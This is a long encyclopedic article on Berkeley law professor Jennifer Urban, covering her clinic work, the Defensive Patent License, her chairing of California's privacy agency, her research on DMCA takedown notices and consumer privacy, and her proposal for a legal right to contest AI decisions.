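# Jennifer Urban: From Berkeley Law Clinic to California Privacy Regulator

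## Education, legal practice, clinics and appointment

Jennifer M. Urban chairs the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency and is a clinical professor at the University of California, Berkeley, law school. The agency, known publicly as CalPrivacy, writes and enforces rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which gives California residents rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed her as the agency's first chair in March 2021. She was still chair when the board called its meeting of 5 and 6 November 2026, according to the agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026). Her academic work covers copyright takedown, consumer privacy and the right to challenge decisions made by AI systems.

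### Training and posts

Urban studied biology at Cornell, concentrating on neurobiology and behaviour, and then law at Berkeley, where she also earned a certificate in law and technology. She was the first fellow of Berkeley's Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic, according to her biography in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *About CalPrivacy*.

The dates come from the California Attorney General's press release on Urban's appointment, *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (2021). She was in private practice from 2000 to 2001, in the intellectual property group of Venture Law Group, a Silicon Valley firm. She held several junior posts at Berkeley from 2002, then moved in 2004 to the University of Southern California (USC), where she founded the Intellectual Property and Technology Law Clinic and directed it until 2009.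 In 2007–2008, she was also a visiting associate professor at Stanford and interim director of its Cyberlaw Clinic. She returned to Berkeley in 2009.

One early project, Chilling Effects, outlasted these moves. The writer Cory Doctorow, a former USC colleague, credited Urban with co-creating this public archive of legal demands to remove material from the internet. C4SIF's *Defensive Patent License Created to Protect Innovators from Trolls Probably Won't Work* (2012), by a critic of the patent system, reprints the post in which he did so. Urban later studied the same kind of document in her research on takedown notices.

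In 2021 the Attorney General's office announced Urban as clinical professor and director of policy initiatives at the Samuelson clinic "since 2009", but she held neither title in 2009, the year she returned. Schultz and Urban (2012), *Protecting Open Innovation*, lists both authors as assistant clinical professors. The organisers of the OpenAIR 2013 conference listed her as assistant clinical professor and director of the clinic in *Research on Intermediary Liability* (2013). By December 2014 her co-author was calling her a clinical professor, and she was still directing the clinic when the Daily Journal profiled her in *Jennifer M. Urban*, probably in 2016 or 2017. She therefore gave up the directorship between that profile and March 2021, although Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Members Announced* (2021) still described her as the clinic's director on the day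 of her appointment. In 2022 Berkeley Law listed Catherine Crump as director and Urban as director of policy initiatives, a title Urban still holds.

### What a technology law clinic does

A law school clinic is a course in which students do real legal work for clients under a professor's supervision. *Looking Back (and Ahead!) at the Samuelson Clinic's 25th Anniversary* (Hall, 2026) describes clinics as "part classroom, part law office, part public-interest institution". The Berkeley clinic is named after the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, and its founding director was Deirdre Mulligan. Berkeley advertised the clinic as the first of its kind, according to eWeek's *Pamela Samuelson*.

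The work usually starts with choosing a client. People and non-profit groups who could not otherwise afford a technology lawyer bring in their problems, and the professor picks those that raise a question worth teaching and that students can move forward in a semester or two. A small team interviews the client and works out what would help, which is often not a lawsuit. The students research the law and write a draft, which may be a court brief or comments to an agency that is writing rules. The professor, as the lawyer responsible for the work, sends the draft back until it is good enough to go out under the clinic's name.

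The Samuelson clinic's work often results in a report or a guide. The clinic helped produce a report on how gaps in affordable internet access keep people from the courts and from civic life. It also collaborated on *Writing About Real People*, a guide to defamation, privacy and publicity rights for nonfiction writers, which Berkeley Law (2024) included in its annual report on the clinics. Both date from after Urban handed over the directorship, and Berkeley Law credits them to the clinic rather than to her, but they show the kind of work she taught students to do.

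### The Defensive Patent License

The legal instrument that carries Urban's name is a patent licence she devised with Jason Schultz, then her colleague at Berkeley and later a professor at New York University. It grew out of talks with potential users. Brewster Kahle, founder of the non-profit Internet Archive, supplied its principles: patent holders publicly commit to using their patents defensively, anyone who makes the same commitment can use those patents for free, and the bargain ends for anyone who breaks it.

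A patent lets its owner sue others who use an invention. Technology companies collect patents partly as a deterrent, because a rival who sues can then expect a countersuit. Writers of free software and other people who share their inventions have mostly not done this. Schultz and Urban gave three reasons. Patents cost a lot to obtain and enforce, many programmers object to them on principle, and a later owner could use a patent acquired for defence to attack. When the software company Commerce One went bankrupt, for instance, its assets included 39 patents covering broad aspects of web services.

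Their answer to the third worry was to bind the patent itself. They conceded that reform by Congress or the courts might be better, but because neither had shown much interest in it, they argued that sharing communities should take out patents and pool them.

The current text of the Defensive Patent License, version 1.1, is on its *Download License* page. A member promises to license every patent it owns or later acquires to every other member free of charge. It must not sue another member for infringement unless that member has sued it first. If it sells a patent to an outsider, the buyer must accept the same terms. In exchange, the member can get a free, worldwide licence to the other members' patents for as long as those patents last. A member that breaks the rules on suing or selling can lose its licences.

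To join, a newcomer publicly announces the commitment, then writes to any member whose patents it wants to use, accepting the licence and including a link to the announcement. The member does not have to reply. Suppose a start-up with two patents joins when the existing members hold two hundred. It can no longer charge those members for using its two patents, but it can use their two hundred for free and can still charge or sue anyone outside the network. A newcomer with no patents gets the same deal, as long as it commits any it acquires later.

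A member must give 180 days' notice before leaving the network. The licences it has already granted stay in force, but the rules for the licences it has received changed between drafts. In the 2012 design, the remaining members could revoke them at will. Under version 1.1, the leaver keeps them, but each remaining member may start charging a fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory royalty. This makes joining less risky for a company whose products might come to depend on other members' patents, but it also makes leaving easier. According to the blog post *Defensive Patent License 1.0 birthday*, version 1.0 did not allow members to use the patents to clone one another's products. Version 1.1 has no such exception.

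The licence has obvious limits, some of which Schultz and Urban recognised. A "patent troll" makes nothing and earns its money by demanding payment on patents it has bought. A pool of defensive patents does not deter it because it has no products to countersue over. The licence can only stop trolls from using members' own patents against other members. C4SIF makes a more fundamental objection that even if every bad patent were gone, companies could still use the remaining ones to squelch competition. That is an argument against patents themselves, whereas Schultz and Urban had chosen to work within the existing system.

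Bitcoin developers raised a more practical complaint. One pointed out in *DPL is not only not enough, but brings unfounded confidence to Bitcoin*, a post on the bitcoin-dev mailing list, that the licence still lets members enforce their patents against anyone who has not joined, which would include most Bitcoin users. This is deliberate, because it gives outsiders a reason to join, but it does little to help users who have never heard of the licence. In July 2016, the Bitcoin company Blockstream dealt with the problem by adding a separate pledge to use its software patents only in defence, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

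In a newspaper column that Schultz (2014) reposted on the Defensive Patent License's website, Urban compared the licence with a rival idea, Twitter's promise to give its engineers a veto over any offensive use of patents on their inventions. She liked the promise but noted that it depended on the wishes of individual inventors, whom a later owner could pressure or pay off. Under the licence, no inventor can waive the obligation on another member's behalf.

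Few people or companies adopted the Defensive Patent License. Urban and Schultz presented version 1.0 to about 50 people at the Internet Archive in November 2013, and the Internet Archive declared itself a member. In December 2014 John Gilmore, a co-founder of the EFF, put 23 patents on low-power screens under version 1.1. Blockstream and the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd followed in 2016, though Todd's *Defensive Patent License Offer* stated that neither he nor his companies owned any patents. *A Blockchain-Specific Defensive* (2018), by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, gave the Internet Archive and Blockstream as its examples of users. None of these is a large patent holder. The drafters had expected this at the start, because a company with thousands of patents gives up far more than it gains by joining a small pool. They hoped that joining would become worthwhile for such companies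 as the pool grew, but there is little sign that it did.

### The appointment of March 2021

On 3 November 2020 California voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, which expanded the CCPA and created the agency. State officials named its first board on 17 March 2021. Under the law, the Governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Newsom chose Urban and John Christopher Thompson, who handled government relations for the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. The other three were Angela Sierra, a veteran of the state Department of Justice; Lydia de la Torre, a privacy law teacher; and Vinhcent Le, a lawyer at the Greenlining Institute who worked on algorithmic bias.

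Urban's seat did not need Senate confirmation. It paid $100 for each day of official work, and she kept her post at Berkeley. Members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for at most eight consecutive years, so her time on the board must end by March 2029. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Handbook* (2024) contains these terms and the working rules below. The board adopted the full handbook in December 2024, though several of its policies are older.

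The board decides policy, adopts regulations and hires the executive director, who runs the agency from day to day. It also gives the final ruling in the agency's own enforcement cases. Its members may set general priorities for the enforcement staff but must keep out of particular investigations, so that they don't help build cases they will later judge. California's open-meetings law also bars a majority of the members from discussing board business in private.

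The chair has more influence than the other four members, but not much more formal power. Urban draws up the agenda with the executive director, runs the meetings, speaks for the board to legislators and the press, and forms subcommittees with the board's consent. She may not present a view as the board's unless the board has adopted it. She also cannot easily keep a subject off a future agenda, because any two members can have an item added unless a majority objects.

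She can act alone in the agency's name only between meetings, and only if the executive director is incapacitated or the post is vacant. Even then, she cannot make rules or resolve enforcement cases. Smalley (2026) reported on 24 November, in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, that Tom Kemp, the executive director, would start another job in January, so this provision may soon apply.

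The new agency took over writing privacy rules from the Attorney General, but the two share enforcement. The agency brings its cases before an administrative law judge. If it proves a violation after a hearing, it can order the business to stop and to pay a fine, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.199.55*. The Attorney General instead sues for civil penalties in court. When both want the same case, the agency must pause its own action or investigation if the Attorney General asks, according to Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020). The version that Counsel Stack carried in 2026 keeps that rule. The agency could not begin enforcement until 1 July 2023, according to JD Supra, so its first two years were bound to go to hiring and rulemaking.

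Commenting on the appointments, Stauss (2021), a privacy lawyer, thought the agency could become one of the most important data privacy authorities in the world because of the size of California's economy. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Board Poised to Tackle Tech Equity* (2021) reported that others expected the agency to take up children's privacy and fairness in technology. The law also required it to write rules on automated decisions, a subject on which Urban published an article that same year.

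The business response was polite but wary. In CalChamber Alert's *California Officials Announce Appointments to California Privacy Protection Agency Board* (2021), the state's Chamber of Commerce congratulated all five members but said only time would tell whether the board would serve as "an example or a warning" to other places. Urban addressed business concerns in her own statement, writing that companies "need clear rules and a level playing field", a line quoted in MLex's *Chair of new California Privacy Protection Agency Board lauds state's leadership* (2021).

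The agency barely existed at first. Six months after her appointment, Urban was still reviewing options for office space and asking what help the Attorney General's staff could provide (Urban, 2021, *Chairperson's Update*). Her slide of priorities listed only people, systems and substance.

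## Research on takedown notices and consumer privacy

Most of Urban's empirical research concerns notice and takedown, the procedure by which an online service removes material after a copyright owner complains. Congress created it as a compromise in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Web hosts, search engines and similar services gained a "safe harbor" from having to pay for their users' infringement. In return, copyright owners gained a way to resolve claims without a lawsuit, which Karaganis and Urban described as cheap and relatively fast in *The Rise of Robo Notice* (2015). Urban has also done a smaller body of research with her Berkeley colleague Chris Hoofnagle on what consumers know when they trade personal information for a service.

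### The takedown procedure, step by step

The copyright owner, or an agent, sends the service a notice that must identify the copyrighted work and the allegedly infringing material, including where that material is located. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that the notice is accurate. The penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim of authority to act for the owner, not to the claim of infringement.

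The service must then promptly remove the material or the link to it. No court reviews the claim first. A service may reject a notice it thinks is wrong, but it then risks losing the safe harbor, and damages for infringement can reach $150,000 per work. Removing the material is therefore much safer for the service, even when the material is lawful.

A service that hosts material for a user must tell the user when it removes that material. The user can dispute the removal by sending a counter notice, which discloses the user's name and address to the complainant. The complainant then has ten business days to sue. If no lawsuit follows, the host must restore the material between the tenth and fourteenth business day. If the complainant sues, the material stays down while the case is pending.

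In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield identified several points at which a mistaken complaint can go uncorrected. Suppose a studio's software mistakes a student's film review for a pirated copy. If the notice goes to a search engine, the student may never hear of it, because search engines have no duty to tell people that their pages have been delisted. If it goes to a video host, she hears only after the review has been removed, and to contest the removal she must give the studio her address and risk a lawsuit. Even then, she waits about two weeks, and the host's terms of service may let it leave the review down anyway. She could sue the studio, but she would have to prove that it knowingly misrepresented the facts, and she could recover only provable losses.

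Correcting a mistaken takedown can be worthless if it comes too late. In October 2008, three weeks before the presidential election, John McCain's campaign complained to YouTube, which had removed some of the campaign's videos after copyright claims and was insisting on the waiting period before restoring them. Seltzer recounts in *DMCA and Chilling Effects On Free Speech* that the campaign asked for a full legal review of notices against candidates' videos. Urban later returned to takedown as a model for challenging AI decisions.

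### The 2006 study

Urban was at the University of Southern California when she first measured how often takedown notices are doubtful. In *Efficient Process or Chilling Effects* (2006), Urban and Quilter examined all 876 notices submitted to the Chilling Effects archive between January 2002 and August 2005. Nearly 10% failed to meet the statute's requirements. Another 31% raised a serious question about the copyright claim. Some of these concerned material that copyright may not protect, and others concerned a possible fair use, such as criticism or parody, which the law allows without the owner's permission.

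The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016) called this study the field's long-standing "gold standard". The study described a system in which people wrote and read most notices themselves. The film and music industries together accounted for only 3% of the notices sent to search engines. Within a few years, both industries were using software that searched the web and sent millions of complaints.

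### Three studies of everyday practice

For the 2016 report, Urban worked with Joe Karaganis of the American Assembly, a policy institute at Columbia University, and Brianna Schofield of the Berkeley clinic. In their first study, which was qualitative, they surveyed and interviewed 29 online services and six large senders of notices, promising them confidentiality. They started from the 100 busiest websites in the United States and asked respondents to pass the survey on, which brought in many kinds of service but not a statistically representative sample. They did not interview people whose material had been taken down.

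Most of the services still had staff read each notice, and nine of the 29 received fewer than 100 a year. Another group received tens of thousands or millions and used software to process most of them. Some services went beyond the law's requirements, such as by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly.

Most services told the researchers that they removed material when in doubt. Four complied with every request. One that reviewed doubtful cases said it was "betting the company" each time it rejected a notice. Only one respondent saw more than a handful of counter notices a year. Services thought their users were too frightened, or knew too little copyright law, to send them. Copyright owners had a different complaint. One had received seven counter notices in two years. Two resulted from its own administrative errors, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian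 torrent sites that knew it would not sue them in those countries.

The second study used Lumen, the new name of the Chilling Effects archive. Urban and colleagues obtained every unredacted notice from May to October 2013. A single notice can list hundreds of links, so they treated each complaint about a link as a separate request. The 288,675 notices contained more than 108 million requests, from which they drew a random sample of 1,826. Software filled in basic facts such as the sender's name. Following a detailed handbook, trained law students then compared the copyrighted work with the material at the link and recorded any problems. Urban and colleagues spot-checked the results.

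Almost all the requests were automated and sent on behalf of large companies. Google's web search received 99.8% of the requests, and agents rather than copyright owners sent 91.8% of the requests in the sample. More than two-thirds of the links led to torrent or file-search sites, which supports the copyright owners' account that they focus on the worst offenders.

In 4.2% of the sample, the material plainly was not the work named in the complaint. At that rate, about 4.5 million requests would have been mistaken across the six months. An agent protecting HBO's series *Girls* reported an episode of *New Girl*. A British record industry body looking for songs by Usher reported a film called *The House of Usher*. Some senders had also failed to update their lists of targets. MarkMonitor, for example, sent more than 57,000 requests about links to four file-sharing sites that had closed at least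 eight months earlier.

The authors separately counted the 28.4% of requests that raised other questions about their validity. Many pointed to a page of search results without making clear which item was the problem. Others concerned remixes or cover versions that might be fair use. A person should have reviewed these requests, but the coders did not establish that they were wrong.

For the third study, the team took a random sample of 1,732 of the 33,409 requests to Google Image Search in the same archive and coded them in the same way. Individuals and small businesses sent most of the sampled requests, apparently by hand. One woman in Sweden, called Ella Miller in the study, sent 52.9% of them. Her complaints were mainly about posts she considered defamatory or harassing, and none was about copyright, so she was using the wrong procedure. With her requests included, 70.2% of the sample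 raised serious questions. Without them, the share was 36.8%, still higher than among the automated requests.

| Question raised | Automated requests, mostly to web search | Image Search requests, without Miller's |
|---|---|---|
| Any of those below, or another | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Work or material not clearly identified | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Subject matter unsuited to a copyright complaint | 2.3% | 15.1% |
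| Sender may not own the copyright | few or none | 6.1% |

The software's mistakes were mostly misidentifications, while individuals often misunderstood what copyright covers. One French theme park wanted an image removed because it no longer matched the park's branding. Mistakes by individuals may also do more harm per request. Excluding Miller's requests, about 40% of the image requests concerned social media, personal websites or blogs, where removal is more likely to silence an ordinary person than a pirate site.

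### Reforms and objections

Urban and colleagues wanted senders to swear under penalty of perjury that the claim itself was accurate. They proposed making it easier for people to recover damages for bogus notices and raising the penalty for sending them. They also wanted to abolish the ten-day wait before material goes back up, reduce the threat of huge damages that pushes services to remove material, and collect all notices and counter notices in a central, searchable archive. They argued that filtering and other measures beyond the law's requirements should stay voluntary because smaller services could not afford them.

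Critics who sided with copyright owners responded within weeks. Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, called the report "a policy piece masquerading as an independent study". They objected that almost all the data came from one search engine, Google. Delisting a page from Google leaves the page online, and Google has no uploader to notify, so these requests are weak evidence of how takedown works on YouTube or Facebook.

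This objection is sound but limited, and the authors had largely made it themselves. They stated that Google received 99.4% of the notices in their data, that YouTube was missing, and that nobody could extrapolate the results to all notices. The limitation matters most for counter notices. The authors took the absence of counter notices from the two samples as further evidence that the counter notice process fails, but the law does not require search engines to offer that process. Their case on that point rests on the interviews.

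The criticism of the sample's size is much weaker. A random sample of 1,826 has a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points, and that margin would be almost the same if the archive held one million requests instead of 108 million. Madigan and Hartline also suspected that the researchers had selected "tranches" of interesting notices, but the main sample came from the whole archive, and the only tranche was the requests to Image Search.

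Madigan and Hartline rightly pointed out that remixes and covers are not automatically fair use. The coders flagged features that favoured a fair use defence but did not carry out the full legal analysis, so the report does not prove that nearly 30% of takedowns are wrong. Plain mismatches made up 4.2%. However, some of the coding choices probably lowered the totals. In 26% of the main sample, the coders could not examine the material, often because it was already gone, and they assumed that the complaint was valid unless something else suggested otherwise.

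Madigan and Hartline also cited Google's compliance with 97.5% of requests, and a critique published by Nova Southeastern University put the rate at 97%. But a high compliance rate doesn't show that the requests were valid. Google took down 58.8% of the links in the Image Search complaints, even though about 70% of the sampled requests raised serious questions. If both rates describe the same requests, at least about 29% were questionable but still granted.

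Commentators also disagreed about what the scarcity of counter notices showed. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that mistakes must be rare because film companies had sent 25 million notices in six months and received only eight counter notices. Techdirt's *DMCA's Notice And Takedown Procedure Is A Total Mess* (2016) called this argument misleading. The Lumen data support Techdirt, since the sampled requests included dozens of plain mismatches, yet the researchers found no use of the counter notice process.

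The Nova Southeastern University critique also pointed out that Google had helped fund the research through a gift to the American Assembly. The researchers disclosed this and stated that no funder had directed the work or reviewed it before publication, but Google had an obvious interest in the subject. The critique also complained that the proposed legal reforms all burdened senders rather than online services. That is largely true, although the researchers did urge services to adopt better checks voluntarily. One weakness of their plan to end the ten-day wait is that a pirate abroad could get a film back online at once by sending a false counter notice, while its owner was still deciding whether to sue.

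Madigan and Hartline had also called the data secret. According to The Takedown Project (2018), the research network behind the report, the authors released their coded samples in March 2017 to anyone who accepted certain research ethics conditions, kept the interviews confidential, and answered another critic, George Ford, that June. The report's March 2017 edition added two appendices and made only minor corrections. The quantitative studies then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017), *Takedown in two worlds*.

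Daniel Seng, a law professor in Singapore, later analysed a larger set of three million notices that Google received between 2011 and 2015, and found that almost all of them met the purely formal requirements. Urban and colleagues had seen the same pattern, and credited online forms that rejected incomplete complaints. Such forms can require an email address but cannot check whether a link leads to the right film.

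The US Copyright Office gave more weight to copyright owners' complaints. In May 2020, after a study of several years, it concluded that the balance Congress had intended in section 512 had tilted against them. It suggested adjustments rather than wholesale change. EFF (2020) cited Urban's research in its comments on that review and listed baseless complaints against political speech, including one that led a service to disable access to a political debate. Rose also cited the research in Senate testimony, and described how the television company Starz had used takedown notices to remove tweets and articles reporting a leak of its shows. The two sides were partly looking at different problems, since the Copyright Office was concerned with how much infringing material stays up or returns, which Urban and her colleagues never set out to measure.

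### What "privacy pragmatists" know

The counter notice protects only users who understand their position well enough to act. American consumer privacy law has relied on a similar assumption in its approach known as notice and choice. A company publishes a privacy policy, and consumers are supposed to read it and choose the services that suit them. Hoofnagle and Urban (2014), in *Alan Westin's Privacy Homo Economicus*, tested what that approach assumes about consumers.

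The scholar Alan Westin used surveys to divide Americans into three groups. He typically asked whether people agreed that consumers had lost all control over how companies used their information, that most businesses handled it properly, and that existing laws and practices gave reasonable protection. "Privacy fundamentalists" agreed with the first statement and rejected the other two. The "privacy unconcerned" did the opposite. Westin called everyone else "privacy pragmatists" and described this group, usually the largest, as weighing the benefits of a service against the loss of privacy. If most people do weigh the two, companies have a reason to offer the privacy that customers want, and regulators seldom need to intervene.

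Hoofnagle and Urban first objected to the logic of Westin's method. None of its three statements tests whether a person weighs anything, and someone who gives mixed answers, for whatever reason, is classed as a pragmatist by default. They then turned to national surveys they had conducted over four years, which covered privacy rules and business practices as well as attitudes. The people Westin's method labels pragmatists had large gaps in their knowledge of what businesses do with personal information.

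In a shorter paper from the same year, *The Privacy Pragmatist as Privacy Vulnerable*, Urban and Hoofnagle explained why the gaps matter. Many consumers wrongly believe that strong protections already exist, so they see no need to compare services on privacy. A woman who installs an app because she thinks the law forbids it to sell her data has not agreed to the sale. She was mistaken about the law, and a company that counts her choice as a preference will conclude that customers don't mind. The paper's title echoed a distinction between the "privacy resilient" and the "privacy vulnerable" in Whittington and Hoofnagle's *Unpacking Privacy's Price* (2012).

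The surveys also suggested that people dislike many of the privacy trade-offs they make. In *Mobile Phones and Privacy* (2012), a telephone survey of 1,200 households, Urban, Hoofnagle and Su Li found that large majorities rejected several kinds of data collection that companies then practised. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about what people knew, because respondents could refuse an app's terms over the telephone without giving up the app. The surveys therefore cannot show how many informed consumers would actually go without it.

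Even so, the findings undermine notice and choice in its usual form. A longer or clearer privacy policy is little help to someone who sees no reason to open it. Hoofnagle and Urban called for new research and for policy that addresses both the gaps in consumers' knowledge and the limits of their rationality. Others have questioned the focus on individual choice itself. Austin (2019), in *Re-Reading Westin*, warned that the law might protect a narrow form of individual control while ignoring a more general erosion of privacy.

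## The proposal for a right to contest AI decisions

The counter notice shows that a legal right of appeal can go almost unused. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Urban and Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, considered how to design a better one for decisions made by AI. They asked what people should be able to do when software refuses them a loan or a university place. To contest a decision here means to challenge it before someone who can change it.

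### Audits and appeals

Most American proposals of the time would have regulated AI systems as a whole, through measures such as audits, which check a system's results across many people, and impact assessments, in which an organisation works out whom its system might harm. These measures might reveal that a lender's software turns down too many applicants from one neighbourhood, but they don't help an individual applicant whose file lists a stranger's debt by mistake.

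The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, both puts duties on organisations and lets individuals contest certain automated decisions. Brazil's 2018 data protection law included a right to request a review, and Canada's privacy commissioner recommended a right to contest in November 2020.

Yet Kaminski and Urban found that few people had considered what such a right should contain. Scholars had written a great deal about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, but much less about what they could do with one. Regulators had offered no meaningful guidance either. Kaminski and Urban proposed an individual right in addition to audits and assessments.

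### Why individuals, and why private companies

Kaminski and Urban modelled the right on due process, the principle that anyone facing a serious decision should get notice, a hearing and a fair decision-maker. One reason for the right is that it can make decisions more accurate. A loan applicant knows things about her own life that the lender's data lack, and she has a stronger motive to find a mistake than the employee who supervises the software. That employee may also trust the software too readily, which is called automation bias. A single challenge can expose a fault that affects many other people, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out about government systems.

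Another reason for a right to contest is that contestation may be valuable in itself, even when the decision stays the same. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, count Kaminski and Urban among the scholars who hold this view.

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments but not private companies such as banks. Kaminski and Urban nonetheless saw merit in a right to contest that applied to these companies too, though it would require legislation. Congress set a precedent in 1974 when it imposed an appeal procedure on credit card issuers. A wrongful refusal from a bank can also do as much damage as one from a welfare office.

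The obvious difficulty is cost, and the authors conceded that it was unclear how much appeals would reduce the savings from automation. Suppose a lender automates 100,000 decisions a year, 2% of applicants contest them, and each review takes an hour. The reviews would take 2,000 hours, or roughly one full-time employee. At the same rates, a video platform that makes 100 million decisions a year would need about a thousand employees. The right is therefore much easier to defend for loans than for routine content moderation.

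A company that reviews its own decisions has an interest in confirming them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests a structurally separate appeals unit inside the company, with an outside regulator, tribunal or ombudsman above it. Companies would also publish figures showing how appeals change outcomes.

### Four types of contestation

Kaminski and Urban sorted contestation procedures along two axes. The first runs from rules to standards. Under a rule, legislators or regulators set the details in advance, such as what notice a person must get and how long each side has to respond. A standard "merely states that there is a right to contest" (quoted in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, 2025) and leaves others to work out the procedure later.

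The second axis runs from procedural to substantive contestation. Procedural contestation gives people a way to challenge a decision, while substantive contestation also gives them grounds for the challenge because the law specifies what would make the decision wrong.

The article illustrated the resulting four types with existing procedures. Under these definitions, they fall roughly as follows:

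| | Mainly procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Article 22 of the GDPR | EU "right to be forgotten" |
| **Rule** | Copyright notice and takedown | Fair Credit Billing Act |

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions where a contract requires the automation, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person contest the decision. Where a national law authorises the decision, that law must supply the safeguards. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 gave people a month to ask for reconsideration or a new decision, which brought the British version closer to a specific rule. Article 22 itself does not explain how a challenge should proceed or what would make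 a refusal wrong, so organisations must interpret their own obligation until a regulator or court steps in.

Copyright takedown has exact steps and deadlines, but they don't help much if the person they are meant to protect is afraid to send a counter notice. The procedure's place in the table is debatable, since copyright law supplies the grounds for a complaint. But the service can follow the whole procedure without deciding whether the material infringes.

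The Fair Credit Billing Act puts more of the work on the company. A cardholder can dispute billing errors such as a charge for the wrong amount or a missing credit for returned goods, according to lawyers at the firm Troutman. The cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing the error and need not contact the merchant first. The card issuer must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days, according to Redo's merchant guide, *The Fair Credit Billing Act, and your warning*. The cardholder risks very little compared with someone sending a counter notice.

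Even this law is less substantive than it looks. One of the Troutman lawyers calls it "more of a procedural statute", because it deals less with whether the bill was wrong than with whether the issuer followed the procedure. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, an issuer closed a customer's dispute about defective goods because it had received no documents describing the defect, and told her that the charge would go back on her bill. Six weeks later she sued, claiming that the investigation had not been reasonable.

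The right to be forgotten lets Europeans ask search engines to remove results about them that are outdated, irrelevant or excessive. It rests on a 2014 ruling in a case brought by Mario Costeja, a Spaniard. The ruling applied existing data protection law to search results and, as *Contemporary Practical Alternatives to a "Right To Be Forgotten"* notes, did not purport to create a new right. It supplied grounds for removal but left search engines to devise a procedure. Google therefore makes the first decision on whether a person's privacy outweighs the public's interest, and the page's publisher need not take part. Strong grounds without a set procedure can thus leave a company to judge disputes between other people by its own methods.

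### A refused loan under a standard and a rule

According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, Kaminski and Urban's recommendations for AI decisions include meaningful notice and explanation, an opportunity for human review, and a process for correcting wrong outcomes. How useful these protections are depends on how fully the law defines them.

Suppose a bank's software gives Ana a score of 610 and refuses anyone below 640. It has counted a $9,000 debt that belongs to another person with the same name. Under a bare standard, the law gives her only the right to contest the refusal. She writes to the bank, where an employee sees the 610 and confirms the decision in one sentence. Ana still doesn't know about the debt. If she thinks the review was inadequate, she must persuade a regulator or a court, which first has to decide what an adequate review would have been.

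Now suppose the rule is detailed and its grounds for challenge include inaccurate data. The bank must send Ana her score, the cut-off and the main data behind the result. She spots the debt and disputes it within the 60 days allowed. A reviewer with the power to reverse the decision has 30 days to check the record, correct it and run the application again. The new score is 655, and Ana gets her loan.

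The rule works less well for complaints that its drafters did not foresee. If Ana's data were correct but the software ignored loans she had repaid abroad, her objection might not fit any of the listed grounds. A standard would let her make that argument. Legislators could add a general ground to the rule, but banks and applicants would then be less sure which complaints it covered. A rule with deadlines but no grounds would be worse for Ana than either a standard or a rule with listed grounds, because the bank could comply by refusing her again before the deadline.

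American law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit and lets consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. A new right would therefore probably change less in lending than in fields without such rules.

### Huq's alternative: a better machine

A year before Kaminski and Urban's article, Aziz Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, questioned in *A Right to a Human Decision* whether people should have a right to human judgment at all. He considered four possible justifications: greater overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, defects in how machines reach decisions, and wider harm to society. He concluded that none supports a general right. Human decisions can be much worse than a machine's. Under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water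 pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer.

Huq proposed a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a lender's model is well calibrated if about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk of default do default. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality. He would not use machines for moral judgments, or where there is nothing suitable for them to predict.

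This argument does not refute Kaminski and Urban's proposal. A right to contest lets the machine decide first, and Huq thought the real question was when humans get involved, not whether they do. He also limited his analysis to government decisions. But his argument counts against careless human review. If a bank's reviewers predict defaults less accurately than its software, letting them override scores on instinct will produce more bad loans and more wrongful refusals.

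Statistical calibration is a property of groups. If a model predicts a 20% default rate for 1,000 applicants and exactly 200 default, the prediction was right for the group, even if one applicant was in it only because of someone else's debt. Finding that error means checking that applicant's file. But if the model overstates the risk for a whole neighbourhood, one applicant's appeal will not fix it for the people who never complain. Kaminski and Urban's combination of individual and systemic measures addresses both problems well. Human review is easier to justify when the applicant brings new facts than when the reviewer simply disagrees with the score.

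Individuals must still do a lot to exercise their rights. Solove argues in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* that the law often relies on such rights to do far more than they can. A later article, *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, calls for forms of a group right to contest AI systems. These might help people who have too little information, or too little at stake, to appeal alone.

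### Explanations and evidence

Kaminski and Urban called contestation without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor" (quoted by Metikoš and van Domselaar). Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that an explanation alone is not enough. His example is a loan applicant who learns that she has too little credit history and too much debt for her income. She understands the reasons, but she cannot check that the lender assessed her data correctly, test whether a change would alter the outcome, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

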